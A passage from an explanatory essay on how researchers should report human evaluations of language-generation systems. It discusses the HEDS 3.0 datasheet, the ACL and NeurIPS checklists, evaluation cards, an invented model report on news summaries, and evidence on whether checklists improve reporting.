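Mistakes in the analysis are another reason, and better reporting would help more directly with these. In a study of explanations for fact-checking, both labs recalculated the published scores from the original raters' raw answers. Belz and Thomson report that the labs' results matched neither the published scores nor each other. If the original team had published its analysis code, the labs could have traced the difference.

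No study seems to have tested directly whether better reporting makes human evaluations more repeatable. In the nearest test, which concerns software, Momeni and colleagues watched 47 people try to run published methods for analysing social data. The success rate was 72% with the original documentation, 84% with improved documentation, and 90% with improved documentation and a ready-made computing environment.

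These differences were not statistically significant, as expected with only 10 to 19 people per group. The groups also differed in which versions of the methods they used, as well as in their documentation. Errors caused by the published files fell significantly only in the group with the ready-made environment. The study counted an attempt as successful if the code ran, whether or not it confirmed the original findings.

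A direct test would have some labs repeat a set of published evaluations from the papers alone, while others received the full instructions, rating screen and analysis code. Each group would need several labs, because the meeting summaries show how much two labs can differ even with the same information.

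## What should a report contain?

The Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS) is a form on which researchers record how they ran a human evaluation. It first appeared in 2021, and Shimorina and Belz (2022) revised it in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet* after other teams had tried it. The current version, *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025), also draws on the ReproHum and ReproNLP reproductions. It has 41 questions about the study as a whole and 21 about each criterion, up from 29 and 17 in version 2.0. A study with five criteria therefore needs 146 answers, though many questions are multiple choice.

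| Part | Sample question | Main change in version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Paper and resources | "Where can the main reference for the evaluation experiment be found?" | Separate boxes for each contact detail |
| 2. Systems | "What type of output do the evaluated system(s) generate?" | Clearer wording |
| 3. Outputs, raters and design | "Were any of the researchers running the experiment among the participants?" | Four questions about the type of rater instead of one |
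| 4. Criteria (once for each) | "What is the verbatim question, prompt or instruction given to evaluators" | New questions on whether raters agree with their own earlier answers |
| 5. Ethics | "Which research ethics committee has approved the evaluation experiment" | Clearer wording |

The new questions about raters are the most useful change. In version 2.0, a team could describe its raters as "students" and leave out that they were the authors' own students, working unpaid. Version 3.0 has separate questions on whether the raters were experts, whether they were paid, whether the authors already knew them and whether any were authors.

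Researchers also have to match each criterion to a standard name. Belz and Thomson tell them to rely first on the question that raters saw and last on their own name for the criterion, which makes sense given how many meanings "fluency" has had. Researchers also have to sort criteria into three groups. Some criteria, such as grammaticality, have a clear maximum. For others, such as fluency, an output could always be better. The third group covers features such as specificity, where more is not always better. A mean score for specificity cannot show which system is best unless the researchers say how specific an output should be.

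HEDS is weaker on results. It has no question about pilot studies or the distribution of ratings. Researchers must describe their rules for excluding raters, but they must leave excluded raters out when they report the number of raters. A team that dropped 40 of its 50 raters could answer every question without revealing how many it dropped.

### Other standards

ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for the main language-processing conferences, has authors fill in a shorter checklist based largely on one from NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The checklist's five questions about human participants cover the full instructions, recruitment and pay, consent, ethics approval, and raters' demographics. Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason.

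Individual conferences can shorten the list. *Responsible NLP Checklist* (Ruan and Gurevych, 2026) is a completed copy of the 2026 ACL conference's version, which leaves out the question about demographics. NeurIPS also has rules about how researchers treat participants, including a requirement to pay them appropriately.

Speech researchers have an older standard, ITU's *Mean opinion score interpretation and reporting* (2016), which sets out the minimum information that should accompany a mean opinion score. A tutorial by Fora Soft, a video software company, summarises this as the method, the scale, the panel and the conditions. Without these, a reader can't tell whether two scores of 4.1 mean the same thing.

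Two newer formats fit on a page. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes one of them, a card for evaluations of systems that people interact with. It covers what the researchers evaluated, how, with whom, for how long, and how they checked the evaluation itself. The example card describes a tool that suggests angles for news stories. Twelve professional journalists used it in sessions of up to an hour, and the researchers varied the order of the tools to reduce learning effects. A reader can take in the card within a minute, but it leaves out the questions the journalists answered.

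In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose a card for general-purpose AI models that lists the languages and input types tested, benchmark scores, safety results and any outside risk assessments. They acknowledge that repeating a human evaluation requires knowing its criteria, instructions and procedure, but their sample cards have no fields for these.

The table compares four of these standards, including the 20 details that Mei and colleagues looked for in their audit:

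| Detail | HEDS 3.0 | Mei and colleagues | ACL Rolling Review | EvalCards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact question | Yes | Partly (guidelines for raters) | Yes (full instructions) | No |
| Pilot results | No | Partly (a pilot counts as a quality check) | No | No |
| Rater background | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exclusions | Rules, but not numbers | Rules, but not numbers | No | No |
| Distribution of ratings | No | No | No | No |
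| Uncertainty | Partly (methods for significance and effect size) | Yes | Yes, but under computational experiments | No |
| Raw ratings | Not by name | No | No | No |

A study could therefore satisfy any of these standards and still publish only a mean for each system. Researchers who follow one of them should also report the number of ratings at each point on the scale, include a file of individual ratings and briefly describe the pilot.

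### A model report

This example continues the invented study of news summaries, in which researchers changed their question after three rounds of testing. The main text could read:

> We tested how often systems A and B add unsupported claims when they summarise news. Each system summarised the same 100 articles, drawn at random from three British newspapers. One hundred adults in the UK, recruited through Prolific, each read 14 summaries beside the original articles, seven from each system, without knowing which system wrote them. They answered "Does the summary contain any claim that the article does not support, even if you know it is true?" and rated how easy the summary was to read. We had tested and revised the first question with 24 other people. Raters answered "yes" 12% of the time for A and 20% for B, a difference of 8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 14). Ease of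 reading did not clearly differ. Raters missed many errors. Two journalists found unsupported claims in 14 of 40 summaries, but only 6 of those 14 had been flagged by most of the people who rated them. Our percentages therefore compare the systems and do not estimate their true error rates. B's summaries were also longer, which may explain part of the difference. We excluded 8 of 108 people under a rule we set in advance. Including them reduces the difference to 7 points.

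The appendix would then contain:

- Question: the full instructions, a screenshot, and the labels for ease of reading, which were 1 (very hard), 2 (fairly hard), 3 (neither hard nor easy), 4 (fairly easy) and 5 (very easy).
- Tests: the draft question, what each of the three pilot rounds revealed and what we changed. Nobody from the pilot took part in the main study.
- Raters: all read English fluently and were 19 to 71 years old. None knew the authors. We paid £18 for a session with a median length of 72 minutes, or £15 an hour.
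- Exclusions: eight people answered "no" for a summary of the wrong article. We replaced them.
- Missed errors: the journalists, who did not know which system wrote each summary, found unsupported claims in 5 of 20 summaries from A and 9 of 20 from B. Most raters had flagged 2 and 4 of these.
- Length: A's summaries averaged 92 words and B's 118. For the 38 articles where the two summaries differed by no more than 10 words, B's rate was 5 points higher (95% confidence interval −5 to 15). We decided on this comparison after seeing the ratings.
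- Other threats to validity: we blocked copying and pasting, but some raters may still have used a chatbot. The results may not hold for other kinds of text.
- Analysis: a mixed-effects model with terms for raters and articles, including how each rater and article affected the difference between systems. Simulations gave 80% power to detect a difference of 9 points. The first question was our main comparison.
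- Results: "yes" answers were 84 of 700 for A and 140 of 700 for B. Ratings for ease of reading, from 1 to 5, were 14, 56, 140, 280 and 210 for A, and 21, 63, 154, 273 and 189 for B.
- Agreement: on the first question, two raters gave the same answer 81% of the time (Krippendorff's alpha for yes/no answers was 0.31).
- Files: the dated plan, the summaries, the individual ratings and the analysis code.

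The threats to validity are probably the hardest part to write. A sentence such as "human judgements are subjective" is true of every study, so it doesn't help readers interpret a particular result. The comparison of summaries of similar length is more useful because it shows how much of B's disadvantage might come from its longer summaries. ACL Rolling Review instructs reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations, which may reassure authors who worry about admitting them.

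### The template by Mei and colleagues

Mei and colleagues offer a shorter template, a description of about 160 words of how they read the papers for their own audit. They give the number of papers, the raters' education and training, the agreement between raters and where to find the guidelines, and they disclose that the raters were the authors. They do not mention exclusions or threats to validity. Another team using the template to describe ratings of a system's outputs would need to add the exact question put to the raters.

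Its agreement figures differ from those in the methods section for multiple-choice questions as well as yes/no ones:

| Type of question | Methods section | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 81%, kappa 0.51 | 73%, kappa 0.54 |
| Multiple choice, one answer | 69%, kappa 0.52 | Kappa 0.25 to 0.3 for multiple choice overall |
| Multiple choice, several answers | 53%, kappa 0.46 | |

The methods section also reports that everyone reached 73% agreement after training, so the template may contain figures from an earlier stage. The verbal labels conflict too, since the template calls a kappa of 0.25 to 0.3 "moderate" and the methods section calls 0.46 and 0.52 "fair". The template also dates the hand-read papers to 2023–2025, although they all come from 2024 and 2025.

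This doesn't change the audit's main findings, but it shows that even a team that studies reporting can publish two versions of its figures.

### Preregistration and raw ratings

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting data. Belz and Thomson recommend filling in HEDS at this stage, once the design is final, and updating it afterwards only if something has to change, such as the number of raters.

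A plan is most useful for choices that could change the winner, such as the main comparison, the rule for excluding raters and the method for counting ties. It doesn't improve a badly worded question. Researchers can still explore the data later, as long as they label those results as exploratory, as the model report does for length.

The file of raw ratings should have one row for each answer, listing the rater ID, output ID, system, position in the session, answer and time taken. It should also include ratings from excluded raters, with the reason for each exclusion. The outputs should accompany the ratings whenever copyright and privacy allow. Readers can recalculate an average from the ratings alone, but they need the outputs to judge whether a low rating was fair.

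### Reports from AI developers

Developers often publish a table of scores when they release a model. Dhar and colleagues filled in their cards for three models from the developers' reports. For Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base, they found scores on 11 benchmarks but no stated metric for six of them. They also found no safety results or outside risk assessment.

The card for OLMo 2, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, lists a "win rate" of 29.1 on the AlpacaEval 2 test. A language model picks the winners in that test, but a reader could easily assume that people did. The card does not mention this or name the system OLMo 2 was compared with. Developers should state next to every win rate whether people or software made the choices.

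These examples mostly concern automatic tests of older models, so they are only indirect evidence of how companies report human ratings today. A company that uses a published human evaluation can keep its report short. For example, when Anthropic reported Claude Fable 5.2's score on the Remote Labor Index in November 2026, readers could find the standard for passing a project in the paper that introduced the index. But a new score depends on new judgements, so readers also need to know who the evaluators were and how often they disagreed.

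### Effort, speed and privacy

The most common objection is that full reporting takes too long. People who tried the first version of HEDS found it mostly straightforward but time-consuming, and had trouble with the question about statistical power. Shimorina and Belz acknowledge that the form mainly benefits later researchers, so people will tend to skip it unless a conference requires it. They planned a shorter version that would take half the effort. Belz and Thomson reply that the work gets much easier with practice, but give no completion times.

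A 146-answer form is hard to justify for a quick check of 50 outputs, but a paragraph and a one-page appendix are reasonable, because the team must already have written the question, recruited the raters and chosen an analysis. Page limits are a weak reason to omit these details, since ACL Rolling Review accepts them in supplementary material.

Companies and fast-moving research teams have a stronger case for reporting less, since a team that tests a new version of its model every week would be slowed down by writing a full report each time. Mei and colleagues accept that such teams may reasonably put speed first, but want them to state what they gave up. A weekly test that only guides the team's own decisions needs little more than good notes. If a company uses the result to tell the public that people prefer its model, readers need the details. Most of the report describes the test's set-up,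 and the team can reuse that description until the set-up changes.

Privacy affects both what researchers should collect about raters and what they can publish. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, recommend reporting characteristics such as age, gender, nationality and political orientation when raters judge socially sensitive language. They also warn that reporting standards should not lead researchers to collect sensitive information they don't need. In the study of news summaries, raters' fluency in English matters because it affects whether they understand the articles. Their religion probably doesn't matter, so the researchers should not ask about it. HEDS has separate questions on personal data and on especially sensitive categories.

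### Do checklists change practice?

Authors can also tick boxes without thinking. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers at EMNLP 2025. They classed 44.9% of the justifications for "no" answers as poor or in bad faith because these were very short or empty. Answers contradicted each other in 6% of checklists, which can happen if authors say they used no human participants but also say they reported participants' pay.

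Some short justifications may be adequate, so the first figure could overstate the problem. False "yes" answers are a bigger worry, and authors have a reason to give them. Jinnath and Zhao cite a 2023 study by Magnusson and colleagues of 10,405 submissions, which found that papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. This may be because better papers report more, but an author who sees that pattern will hesitate to answer "no".

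Jinnath and Zhao suggest a minimum word count, which would catch empty answers but could also produce padding. A better solution is to request the information itself, because an author can falsely tick a box saying that the paper includes the instructions. HEDS, for example, requires authors to paste in the question that raters saw. Publishing the completed checklists should also help, because readers can compare the answers with the paper. Accepted papers now appear with their checklists under a policy announced in ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

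The best evidence on whether the ACL checklist improved reporting is discouraging. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. They scored each task by the share of applicable details that the paper reported, then compared the trends before and after the checklist's introduction in 2022. Scores were already rising before 2022 and rose slightly more that year, but they found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement, and scores rose more slowly afterwards.

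Reporting levelled off at about the same time in papers that use people to evaluate models and papers that use them to build datasets. The slowdown therefore can't be explained by evaluation papers becoming more common after 2022, even though they report less than dataset papers.

The study can't show that the checklist failed. It has only four yearly averages from before 2022, a weak basis for predicting what would have happened without the checklist, and no comparison group of similar conferences that didn't adopt one. Researchers may also have started to report more in 2021, when NeurIPS introduced the checklist that ACL based its own on. The score includes details that the ACL checklist doesn't cover, such as training and agreement, so authors could have reported instructions and pay better without raising the score much.

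Nearly all the papers also date from before the conferences began publishing the answers. Jinnath and Zhao have released a dataset that links the EMNLP 2025 answers to the sections the authors cited. Other researchers could use it to check how many of the "yes" answers are true.
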